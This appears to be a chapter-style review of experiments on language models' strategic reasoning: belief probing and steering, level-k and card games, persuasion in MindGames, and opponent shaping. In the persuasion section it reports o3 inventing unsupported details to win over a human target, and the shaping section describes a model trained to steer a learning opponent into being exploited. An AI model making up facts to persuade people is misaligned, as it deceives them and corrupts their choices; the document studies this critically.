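Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the beliefs change as they should with new evidence. In one prompt, the opponent is one of two types. The first chooses A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. By Bayes's rule, each A the opponent plays, whether in round 1 or round 15, should multiply the odds in favour of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. If the odds start even, they should be 2.25 to 1 after one A and about 5 to 1 after two.

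Early on, the beliefs read by the probe changed roughly as Bayes's rule requires. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and the correct changes had fallen below half its starting value. In Llama 3.1 70B, the changes had also become too small, so the model increasingly under-reacted to new evidence. An opponent might exploit this by changing its habits late in a long game.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

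Sobotka and colleagues tested whether these beliefs affect a model's choices by using steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model is running. They took the vector from the probe, so adding it pushed the activations towards a different belief about the opponent. They then checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it makes when the opponent really is different.

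In the repeated games, the choices moved in the expected direction in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, and for all three models in The Chameleon, the result was close to chance. These effects are weak compared with those Li and colleagues obtained in the Othello network, where editing one disc reliably changed the network's predictions of which moves were legal.

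The weak effect has at least two possible explanations. The model may hold an accurate belief and fail to act on it, or it may choose its action using another representation that only partly overlaps with the one the probe found. Sobotka and colleagues reply that in either case the model fails to use accurate, accessible information. This follows from their definition of an internal belief as the best estimate a linear probe can read from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. A sceptic could fairly answer that information with no effect on a model's choices hardly counts as a belief.

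Their strongest evidence, which does not require steering, comes from the repeated two-action games. They compared the model's expected payoff with what it would have earned by choosing the best response to the belief the probe had decoded. The best response earned more in about 95 per cent of games. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama 3.1 70B scored only 34. Acting on the decoded belief would have closed about 96 per cent of the remaining gap.

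The figure of 95 per cent counts even very small losses. A best response always picks one action, while the models spread their probability over both, so a model that gives the right action a probability of 0.99 still earns slightly less than the best response. Sobotka and colleagues got the same overall result when they looked only at each model's most probable action, so this spread alone does not explain the gap. Still, the size of the loss is more informative than the number of games with a loss.

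Many of these games also did not require a forecast. In one of the example prompts, the model earns 4.2 or 4.4 points from action A, depending on the opponent's action, and 9.6 or 7.9 from action B, so B is better whatever the opponent does. The researchers drew each payoff at random, so A beats B against a given opponent action half the time, and the same action is better against both opponent actions in half of all games. Since the models fell short in about 95 per cent of games, they must have fallen short in at least 45 per cent of all games even though the best action did not depend on the opponent's choice.

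Some of these mistakes come from a preference for certain letters. When the best action was called A, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9. When it was called B, they gave it a much lower probability, even if the decoded belief clearly favoured it. The models still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise payoffs.

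A model could also choose well when a probe could decode little about the opponent. In the hardest version of the two-type game, the types differed only in their payoffs, and the model had to work out how each would play. The probes did worse here than when the prompt stated each type's strategy. Yet Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B picked the best response 94 per cent of the time, more often than in the easier versions. They suggest that the model may have worked from the opponent's past moves and the payoffs without identifying the type. If so, how well a probe decodes a model's belief about the opponent is not a reliable guide to how the model will play.

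Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeating the parts of the study that do not need activations. Most of the problems shrank in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning before answering. Their stated beliefs were much more accurate in almost every test, their preference for certain letters mostly disappeared, and their beliefs departed from Bayes's rule more slowly.

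GPT-5.4 mini answered without writing out its reasoning. In the two-action games, it would have earned more by following its own stated belief in only 8.5 per cent of cases. With three actions, this rose to 28.1 per cent. The researchers did not report the same payoff comparison for the two reasoning models, the models most likely to have closed the gap. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from making the reasoning explicit, in this case by having a language model diagram how the opponent decides before predicting its next action.

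### Failures of strategy and failures of competence

Sceptics might take a gap between a model's beliefs and its actions as evidence that it has no strategy. That conclusion is reasonable if the model makes the same choices against every opponent, because it is then not responding to any of them, however well it can describe them when asked. Llama 2 comes close to doing this in rock-paper-scissors.

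However, the same mistakes can occur without an opponent. Suppose a weighted coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time replaces Ben in matching pennies. Ada's calculation stays the same, and she should still choose heads. The opponents in Riemer and colleagues' first experiment and in Sobotka and colleagues' repeated games are, in effect, weighted coins, because they ignore everything the model does. A model that fails to exploit them may just be bad at choosing under uncertainty, and success against them would not show that it understands another mind.

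*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a language model moving around a small world of keys, doors and walls, with no opponent. In three cases the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that a model can fail to act on a correct belief when there is no other agent to anticipate.

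An experimenter could separate the two kinds of failure by running every game twice, once against an opponent and once against a random device with the same probabilities. Doing equally badly in both would point to a problem with the model's general competence, whereas doing worse only against the opponent would mean that something about dealing with another agent causes trouble. These studies did not include this comparison, but the games in which one action was always better serve a similar purpose, because they required no forecast and so mistakes in them cannot be failures of forecasting.

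GPT-5.4's difficulty in hide-and-seek is harder to attribute to a general lack of competence, because the model could follow the opponent's rules when it had them and chose well when it knew the opponent's belief. It did poorly at inferring that belief from the opponent's behaviour, which predicting a weighted coin does not require. This is better evidence of a weakness in anticipating other agents than anything in the older experiments, but it comes from one game, a few dozen matches and a model that developers have since surpassed. It also does not show that the model was only completing patterns, since a player can reason carefully about an opponent and still be wrong about what the opponent believes.

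## Strategic reasoning in unfamiliar games

Most of the games in these experiments are famous, so a language model may have learned the answers in training. Textbooks give their equilibria, and economists have published how people play them. In the game of guessing two thirds of the average, for example, a model that guesses 22 may have predicted that the others will guess 33, or it may have learned from its training text that guesses in the twenties do well.

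*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) used the guessing game and two other classic games to estimate how deeply models reason. The doubt about recall applies to any such result. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that many such studies also used plain prompts without reasoning or tools. To make recall less useful, other researchers have told models how deeply their opponents think, changed the payoffs of familiar games, or generated new games.

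### Separating belief, evaluation and choice

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, argue that neither equilibrium play nor deep reasoning is enough to show strategic thinking. A player must also have a belief about what the others will do, evaluate each action in light of that belief, and choose accordingly. To separate these parts, they tell the model in the prompt that its opponents are, say, level-3 thinkers, and check whether it picks the best response. In other trials they leave the level out and infer the model's belief from its choice and its written reasoning.

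They tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. In their version of the guessing game, eleven players choose numbers between 1,250 and 8,761, and the target is 90 per cent of the average. A level 0 player guesses the midpoint, about 5,006, so a level 1 player guesses 4,505, a level 2 player 4,054 and a level 3 player 3,649. These numbers are unlikely to appear in a model's training data.

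Most of the models could find the best response even to opponents that reasoned fairly deeply, and the reasoning models did clearly better than the others. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli attribute many of the remaining errors to arithmetic. They counted a guess as correct if it was within 5 per cent of the target, and scores improved when they allowed 10 per cent. But each level's guess is exactly 10 per cent below the last, so a guess one level too deep also counts as correct under the wider margin. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models that miscounted the levels.

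When the prompt said only that the other players were human, o3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking most often stopped at level 3. In one run, Claude reached the level-4 guess of 3,285, then went back to 3,650 because it predicted that most players would use one to three levels. A player forecasting the others would do the same.

The researchers also varied the description of the opponents in the standard two-thirds game. All eight models most often played at levels 2 to 4 when told their opponents were human, and all eight played the equilibrium when told they faced copies of themselves. They were evidently not giving the same memorised answer regardless of opponent. But the training text contains a lot about how people play this particular game, so a model could have learned from it that humans stop after a few steps, and its forecast of human play would then come from memory.

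### The money request game

In the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. In the version that Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli used, a level-0 player always asks for 20.

| Level | Expects the other to ask for | Asks for | Earns if the forecast is right |
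|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no forecast | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 2 | 19 | 18 | 38 |
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 37 |

A player who reasons too many steps ahead earns less. Against a level-1 player, who asks for 19, a request for 18 earns 38 and a request for 17 earns only 17. Unlike in the guessing game, the chain of best responses never settles on one number. It reaches 11, the lowest allowed request, at level 9, so a level-10 player can't undercut it and goes back to asking for 20.

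In equilibrium, players therefore choose at random. A player who asks for x earns, on average, x plus 20 times the probability that the other asks for x + 1. This total must equal 20 for every amount that players sometimes request, which fixes the probabilities: 5 per cent for 20, 10 per cent for 19, 15 per cent for 18, 20 per cent for 17, 25 per cent each for 16 and 15, and zero for anything lower.

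None of the models reproduced these probabilities. Even when they identified the equilibrium as random, they usually settled on one or two numbers. In one explanation, o3-mini correctly gave the range as 15 to 20, stated that every number in it earns 20 on average, and chose 15 as the "natural focal point". Choosing 15 does as well as any other number against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, but an opponent who expected it could ask for 14 every time and collect 34 shekels.

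Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli describe this as a shift from step-by-step reasoning to rules of thumb, such as picking the highest, lowest or middle option. They consider these rules new because they do not match the known biases of human players.

Some of the models seem to have reasoned as if they were playing a different, more familiar game. DeepSeek V3 mentioned Nash equilibrium in 466 of 500 explanations, and in 363 of those it asked for less than 15. DeepSeek R1 mentioned it in 345 and asked for less than 15 in only 13 of them. Against an opponent described as an expert, V3's requests were so far from the equilibrium that most must have been close to 11. Choosing the lowest number would be right in the guessing game, where each step of reasoning leads to a lower number. Here, asking for the minimum of 11 earns only 11 unless the other player asks for 12. I think this is one of the clearest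 examples of pattern completion in the study.

### A matrix without a story

Because researchers have written so much about both games, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli also made up a game with no story. Player 1 picks a row, Player 2 picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell. The table lists the rows and columns in the order in which players of increasing depth choose them, and column L, which only a level-0 player would pick, comes last.

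| | K | N | O | P | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 72 | 81 | 48 | 77 | 41 | 63 |
| **B** | 77 | 18 | 84 | 30 | 22 | 56 |
| **D** | 73 | 82 | 24 | 92 | 26 | 37 |
| **E** | 45 | 19 | 85 | 32 | 91 | 26 |
| **F** | 58 | 67 | 25 | 94 | 83 | 48 |
| **A** | 75 | 39 | 8 | 18 | 96 | 27 |

A level-0 Player 2 picks columns at random, so Player 1 should choose C, the row with the highest average (63.7). A level-1 Player 2 expects random rows and picks K, so the best reply is B. A level-2 Player 2 expects C and picks N, so the best reply is D. Against levels 3, 4 and 5, the best replies are E, F and A. Because each level up to 5 requires a different row, a model that gets them all right has almost certainly followed the chain of reasoning. Most models chose correctly at fairly deep levels, as they did in the other games, which is good evidence against memorised solutions.

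This game is weaker evidence of strategy. The two players always receive the same amount, so neither has a reason to hide a plan or mistrust the other. A model can assume that Player 2 has the same goal, so it doesn't have to work out the other player's preferences. The chimpanzees that could predict a rival's choice only while they shared its preference could have done the same. When the prompt doesn't assign a level, a player can look for the biggest number, 96, which is also an equilibrium. Against an opponent described as an expert, the models did lean towards the highest payoff.

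The prompt also guides the model's reasoning by defining the levels, stating which one the opponent uses and instructing the model to follow the chain. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can reason recursively when asked, not whether it would do so on its own. It also cannot isolate the effect of next-token training, because the models tested were finished assistants and the best of them had been through reinforcement learning. It therefore does not establish Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's conclusion that strategic reasoning can emerge from "language modeling objectives alone".

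### Familiar games with changed payoffs

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) changed two familiar games. In their 16-round prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 4 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 1. They then raised the reward for joint cooperation to 6 and cut the lone defector's payoff to 4. This turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's move.

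The table shows the average points each model earned when it played a copy of itself with a plain prompt. The last two rows show what players would earn if both followed a fixed behaviour.

| Player | Original payoffs | Changed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 84.4 |
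| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 32.0 | 68.0 |
| Both always cooperate | 64 | 96 |
| Both always defect | 32 | 32 |

Georgousis and colleagues interpret the scores of 96 as a sign that the strongest models respond to the new incentives, but I don't think the scores can show this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama cooperated in every round under both sets of payoffs, as a model that ignored the payoffs would have done. They did respond to their opponents, since they soon defected against a program that always defected. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking provides better evidence of a response to incentives. It defected throughout the original game, but in the new one its scores averaged 68 and varied widely over five games, which suggests that it cooperated in some games but not in others.

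The researchers also renamed the moves "stag" and "hare" while keeping the original payoffs. The three models that had always cooperated continued to do so, while Mistral Large fell from 61.4 points to 52.6. (This assumes that the paper has swapped the captions of its results for the renamed game and for the game with both changes. Two players cannot both average 6 points a round with the original payoffs.)

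Their second game was rock-paper-scissors with the stakes tripled whenever rock met paper. The equilibrium is to play rock one fifth of the time, paper one fifth and scissors three fifths. Rock then earns an average of −3 × 1/5 + 1 × 3/5 = 0, and paper and scissors also earn 0. Scissors is the most common move because it beats paper, which can now win 3 points and would otherwise be too attractive.

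Many models kept playing each move close to one third of the time, which is the solution of ordinary rock-paper-scissors. An opponent could exploit this by always playing paper, which would score 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 1/3, or about 0.67 points a round. A model that keeps to the ordinary solution after the payoffs have changed behaves as the imitation hypothesis predicts. However, Georgousis and colleagues looked for a shift towards the higher-scoring moves as a sign of reasoning. By that standard, a model that shifted towards paper would seem to have adapted, even though it had only made a new mistake.

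### Depth of reasoning in 22 models

Each of these experiments uses only two or three games. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tested 22 models on 13 games, mostly small payoff tables. They had every model play each game 30 times and estimated its average depth of reasoning, τ, from the choices. Their method assumes that a player's level k varies randomly around τ, and that a level-k player chooses action a with probability proportional to

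exp(γ × k × Uₖ(a))

Here Uₖ(a) is the expected payoff of action a against players of lower levels, and γ measures how consistently players choose the better option. A level-0 player (k = 0) is equally likely to choose any action. The researchers then fit τ and γ to the choices. Allowing for noise improves on checking only whether a model played the equilibrium.

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest estimated depth in seven games. But the estimates for a single model varied widely between games. OpenAI's o1 scored 4.74 in the basic competitive game and 0.14 in the basic mixed-motive game, a kind of prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.08 in the competitive game and 3.55 in the basic cooperation game.

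It is hard to believe that o1 reasons almost five levels deep in one game and hardly at all in another. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player above level 0 defects, so the method treats cooperation as a lack of reasoning. An estimate of 0.14 means o1 defected about half the time. It may have chosen carelessly, or it may have thought about the game and decided to be cooperative, as developers train assistants to be.

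A high estimate can also be misleading. Five models, including o1 and DeepSeek R1, tied for the highest score, 4.225, in both versions of a game where the player does not know which of two payoff tables applies. In the example tables that Jia and colleagues print, the first row gives 10 or 5 points in one table and 8 or 6 in the other, depending on the opponent's choice. The second row gives 7 or 3 in the first table and 5 or 2 in the second. The first row is better in both tables whatever the opponent chooses, so a player can get the top score without considering the opponent.

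The wording of the prompt also affected the estimates. Jia and colleagues assigned the models personas with attributes such as age, sex and religion but kept the payoffs the same. GPT-4o's estimated depth rose with female personas, while Gemini 2.0's fell with personas from sexual minorities. These details would not have affected a program that only solved the payoff table. The models may have been imitating how such a person might choose. But with so many combinations of model and attribute, some differences would appear by chance.

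Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not consistently help either. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (2025), it raised Claude 3 Opus from 1.13 to 4.26 in the competitive game and lowered GPT-4o from 1.54 to 0.51.

### Newly generated card games

The best evidence that models can handle unfamiliar games comes from *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026). It uses a program to generate two-player card games with betting and hidden cards, randomly varying the deck, order of play, betting and bidding rules, chances to peek at the opponent's cards, and scoring. The researchers rejected games that were too long or lopsided, kept 2,000 of 12,351, and selected 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

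One of these games uses a combination of rules that poker books don't cover. Each player holds three cards from a deck of eight. Between two rounds of betting, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50 per cent risk of having to pay a chip. If either player holds a pair, both then choose between moves called Press, Hold and Bluff. The final score is the sum of the cards, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for every king.

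Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches. Each pair played two deals under the same conditions, swapping seats between deals. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, though its lead over GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro was too small to be certain. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was about 3.3 chips a game, measured as one player's gain minus the other's.

Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate the exact equilibrium for 27 of the games. Playing against it, the five strongest models they tested roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips a deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. Against an equilibrium opponent, 99.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's scored decisions were at least as good as any alternative. These results don't cover the hardest games, which are too large to solve.

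The models also ranked similarly in other kinds of game. The researchers used the same software to build three new card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. The models' results in these six games had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their results in the original 50, and 0.90 after controlling for their scores on a general leaderboard, although the second figure is uncertain because there were only ten models. The models therefore seem to differ in some general skill at games.

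In another test, models played against simple programs, which three of the models had written for 20 of the games. The prompt described the program's strategy in full in some matches but not in others. The table shows results from five games in which the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses. A score of 1 is the best response and 0 is the worst, though chance in the deals can push a score slightly above 1.

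| Model | Strategy described | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could find a response very close to the best one when given the rules of a new game and a description of a new opponent. Llama did no better in these games when given the opponent's strategy. Similarly, an older Llama model lost points at rock-paper-scissors even after Riemer and colleagues told it the opponent's next move.

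Shadarevian and colleagues used a language model to rate 9,778 written explanations of moves and found that models did not win more when they reasoned more about their opponents. The models did win more when they reasoned more about hidden cards in games that depend heavily on those cards, and when they planned ahead more in games where later events matter most. Reasoning about opponents may not have helped because each match was a single deal against an anonymous player, with no memory of earlier deals, so a model could learn very little about its opponent.

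### Solving a game and modelling a player

Proponents can reply to the charge of memorisation that models have learned a general procedure for solving games, and that strategic reasoning may be no more than applying such a procedure. A student who learns from a textbook how to compute a best response and then applies the method to a new game is still reasoning strategically. Shadarevian and colleagues similarly say that new games rule out memorised solutions but not the transfer of general strategic knowledge, which they want to measure.

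GPT-5.4's near-perfect replies to the programs support this position. To explain them as imitation, a sceptic would have to claim that the right moves are common in similar texts, although no text describes the game or the opponent. If "similar" included every text about cards and betting, the imitation hypothesis would make the same predictions as the planning hypothesis in these games.

Sceptics can fairly reply that a model can solve a payoff table without modelling anyone. Some of the games above have an action that is always best, and in the game without a story both players want the same thing. In zero-sum games like those in *GENSTRAT*, a player can break even against any opponent by playing the equilibrium. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) supports this reply. It tested six models on rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, and reports that reasoning models did better than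 others when the best move was analytically obvious but struggled to infer an opponent's strategy and adapt to it.

I think the sceptics are right about most of these tests, but "without modelling anyone" is too strong for games with hidden cards. To calculate an equilibrium in such a game, a player has to consider what the opponent would do with each possible hand and what the opponent would conclude from a bet. That is a model of an opponent, but it is the same for every opponent, so it would not help the player notice that Ben shows heads 70 per cent of the time. Good moves also don't prove that a language model did this calculation, since sound rules of thumb about strong and weak hands could often lead to the same bets.

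A longer version of the *GENSTRAT* experiment could test whether models learn about a particular opponent. A model would play many deals of a new game against the same hidden program, with a record of the earlier deals in its prompt. A model that only played the equilibrium would do about as well in the last deal as in the first, while one that worked out the program's habits would win more in later deals. Shadarevian and colleagues leave play over several deals to future work.

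## Experiments on changing what another agent does

The models that played newly generated card games faced each opponent for a single deal, so they could influence it only through their bets. In other experiments, a language model is rewarded mainly for changing what another agent does, either by talking to the agent or by playing against it while it learns.

### Persuading a programmed target

Moore and colleagues' game, MindGames, has three proposals on a subject such as ocean energy, school lunches or the regulation of language models. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three things, which for language models are safety, speed of development and public trust. The persuader starts with all nine of these facts, and the target starts with five. The target likes, dislikes or does not care about each of the three things. In the first experiment, the target is a program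 that adds up the known effects of each proposal and picks the one with the highest total.

In one of the paper's examples, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes safety, speed and trust. The totals below come from one set of effects that fits the example, counting each increase as 1 and each decrease as −1.

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five facts, at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
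| Also that A speeds up development and C weakens safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All nine facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to mention A's advantage and C's drawback but keep quiet about the advantages of B. Talking at random rarely achieves this. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two spoil the result and five make no difference. If a persuader mentions n facts drawn at random, possibly with repeats, the probability of success is

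(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both harmful facts. The bracket is the probability of then getting both useful facts from the other seven. The result is highest when n is 6, at 7.5 per cent. Moore and colleagues rounded this up to 10 per cent and used that as the chance level in the first experiment.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 persuaded the target in 65 per cent of about 200 games when it could see what the target knew and valued, and in 6 per cent when it had to find out by asking. The 124 people who played the same game succeeded 22 per cent of the time with the information shown and 29 per cent with it hidden. Some of them never persuaded the target in up to five games, and a few did so every time. In the 2025 study, Moore and colleagues reported that OpenAI's earlier model o1-preview succeeded 78 per cent of the time with the information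 shown and did not clearly do better than chance with it hidden.

In the hidden condition, people also asked more questions about the target's knowledge or values than o3 did (an average of 6.1 against 4.7) and disclosed fewer facts (2.5 against 5.3). By the formula above, disclosing five random facts would succeed 7.4 per cent of the time, about as often as o3 did. Disclosing two or three random facts would succeed between 2 and 5 per cent of the time, so people were choosing their facts far better than at random.

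One transcript shows what went wrong for o3. The model opened by saying that proposal A would speed up development and increase public trust, and repeated this twice. It didn't ask how the target felt about either effect until its fourth message, and the target disliked both. The model then tried to save its argument by claiming that the effect on safety was about three times as large as the others, although the game doesn't specify the size of any effect.

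Moore and colleagues treat success in the hidden condition as a sign of planning theory of mind, the use of a causal model of someone's mind to decide how to change it. They conclude that o3, which failed in this condition, shows no evidence of it. But the game is easier to win than their description suggests. Because the program only adds up effects, a persuader who knows its values can mention every fact that counts for A or against a rival proposal under those values, and nothing else. Each of these facts raises A's total relative to another proposal, so if any selection of facts can win, this one does. This strategy requires considering the program's values, but not predicting its choice.

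The same rule would also win the hidden condition if the persuader first asked what the target likes and dislikes. The persuader does not need to ask what the target already knows, since repeating a known fact changes nothing. Someone who always asks customers what they want before pitching could therefore do very well out of habit, so the 29 per cent that people achieved is weaker evidence of a causal model of minds than it first appears. Moore and colleagues concede that their chance level does not rule out simple heuristics. The result for o3 is more surprising and narrower. It could evidently select suitable facts when it had the target's values, but it tended to argue before it had them.

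The paper lists other possible reasons for o3's failure. It may have trouble planning over several steps or tracking who knows what, or it may rely on hints that people give in ordinary conversation but this program never does. The program also used GPT-4o to recognise questions and disclosures. In a check of 74 messages from all the experiments, GPT-4o missed 8 of 34 disclosures. These misses could have made a persuader lose some games, but the same classifier was used when o3 succeeded 65 per cent of the time, so they are unlikely to explain the drop to 6 per cent.

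### Persuading people

In the second experiment, people took the place of the program. Moore and colleagues assigned each person a set of values and paid a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third experiment, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table gives the percentage of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

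| Target | o3, shown | o3, hidden | People, shown | People, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65 | 6 | 22 | 29 |
| People with assigned values | 66 | 51 | 35 | 34 |
| People with their own values | 94 | 43 | 54 | 37 |

When the targets were people, o3 no longer did badly without information about them. It outperformed human persuaders in both experiments, but its lead was statistically significant only when the information was shown (p = 0.103 and p = 0.582 when it was hidden).

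These figures come from fewer than half of the games. Moore and colleagues kept 184 of 413 games in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third. They dropped some because a player left, but most because the target's first choice, before any conversation, was not the best one for the target's values. The 94 per cent is 17 games out of 18, from a condition that began with 83. When the researchers included the games with a wrong first choice, o3 still beat people in the shown condition of both experiments, but the gap between o3's shown and hidden results in the third was no longer significant.

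To find out how the persuaders had succeeded, Moore and colleagues worked out what the program from the first experiment would have chosen after each conversation. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, 51 per cent of the human targets chose o3's proposal, but the program would have chosen it only 2 per cent of the time. When the persuaders were human, the figures were 34 and 2 per cent. Both o3 and the human persuaders therefore won people over by means that did not work on the program.

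Some of those means were innocent. People volunteer information. For example, a target who asks which option is best for the environment reveals that they care about it. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its earlier favourite, while a person might choose the one the persuader wanted. In some games the persuader's proposal was also better for the target than the target's first choice. The human targets seldom made mistakes. In the second experiment they chose the same proposal as the program would have in 61 per cent of games, an equally good one in 20 per cent and a better one in 19 per cent.

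In one game from the third experiment, about ocean energy, o3 made up details to support proposal B. It told a target that the proposal's turbines would stand clear of the seabed, that 2 per cent of revenue would restore kelp and coral, and that fish and bird strikes would affect less than 0.01 per cent of local stocks a year. The game specified only whether each proposal would raise or lower energy production, the health of marine life and coastal income. The target chose B. A model trained on a great deal of writing about turbines can supply plausible details about them without considering what a particular listener believes.

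The questions o3 asked are also hard to explain as part of a plan. In the second experiment, it asked 0.4 questions per game when it knew nothing about the target's knowledge and values, and 2.2 when it already had that information. A persuader asking questions to fill gaps in its model of the target would ask more when it lacked the information.

A persuader can evidently change somebody's mind without a plan built on a model of that mind. The same habits, asking few questions and making many claims, failed with the program and worked with people, so the difference lay in the targets. This applies to human persuaders too, who asked people about 1.6 questions a game, compared with 6.1 for the program, and most of whose successful conversations with people would have failed with the program. In the first experiment, though, many people did ask questions when they had to. No comparable result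 exists for models newer than o3 in this game, and a model that simply learned to ask first could get very different results.

### Shaping an opponent that learns

If an opponent learns from experience, a player can influence what it learns without using words, by controlling that experience. Researchers call this opponent shaping. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried it with a method they call ShapeLLM, using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters.

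One copy of the model is the shaper and another is an ordinary learner. Each produces a single token per round, such as C for cooperate or D for defect. Training goes as follows:

1. The two copies play an episode of 20 rounds. The learner's prompt contains the payoffs and both players' previous moves.
2. The training program adjusts the learner's weights to raise its payoff, using the results of that episode.
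3. The two play another episode, and so on until they have played five. The shaper's prompt also contains a running count of every outcome so far, such as how often both players cooperated.
4. The training program adjusts the shaper's weights to raise its total payoff over all 100 rounds.

The researchers repeat this for 200 to 300 rounds of training. The shaper never sees the learner's weights and has no information about how the learner updates them, but its reward depends on the results of those updates.

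In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If the learner starts out cooperating, its opponent can earn 80 points instead of 60 by defecting for one episode. But if this teaches the learner to defect, the opponent earns only 20 points in each of the other four episodes, for a total of 160 instead of the 300 it would have earned by cooperating throughout. The opponent therefore has a reason to keep cooperating only if it is trained on the total rather than on single episodes.

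For comparison, Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two ordinary learners against each other. The table gives average points per round when each pair played again after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
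| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper did far better than it could have by cooperating. It eventually defected nearly every time against an opponent that nearly always cooperated. Early in training it cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to zero.

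Chicken is a game in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 2 points. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, both lose 5. Two ordinary learners settled into a pattern in which one always swerved, and either could end up with the lower score. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, and its opponent learned to swerve.

Shaping can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, both players get 4 points for hunting stag together, but a player who hunts stag alone gets 0, so hunting hare is safer. Ordinary learners ended up hunting hare in 90 per cent of training runs, but when one player was a shaper, both hunted stag. In the last game in the table, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for joint cooperation from 3 to 6, and the shaper led an opponent with the usual payoffs to cooperate as well.

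The opponent in the prisoner's dilemma kept cooperating for 0.10 points a round even though it could have had 1 by defecting, probably because a learner that almost never defects seldom gets to discover that defecting earns more. Another experiment supports this explanation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues listed the two actions in the opposite order, both copies began by choosing the same action about 99 per cent of the time, and in some runs they never changed until the researchers added a reward for trying both. The shaper may therefore have succeeded partly because of a weakness in how its opponent learned.

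The researchers checked whether the shaper's extra information could explain its advantage by giving one of two ordinary learners a count of outcomes so far in the current episode. That learner did no better in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, it usually won with one pair of labels for its opponent's actions and always lost with another, apparently because the labels changed how the opponent played at the start. The information alone was therefore not enough to explain the shaper's advantage, at least when the counts restarted with every episode.

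None of these results required giving the shaper a model of its opponent, and it is not clear that training produced one. In matching pennies, the shaper won almost every round, and the two coins showed heads about as often as tails. A simple rule could produce this result. Suppose that Ada is the shaper and that Ben switches sides whenever he loses. As long as he keeps losing, he alternates between heads and tails, and Ada can match him every time by alternating too. She would need only the rule "switch every round", without any forecast or belief about Ben. Garcia Segura and colleagues do not report whether their models played this way, but the results are consistent with it.

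The shaper's reward depended on how its opponent learned, so its final weights reflect facts about that opponent. But the training program did the trial and error, and the shaper may have only a habit that works on one kind of learner. Its influence on the opponent therefore does not establish that it chose its moves for their effect.

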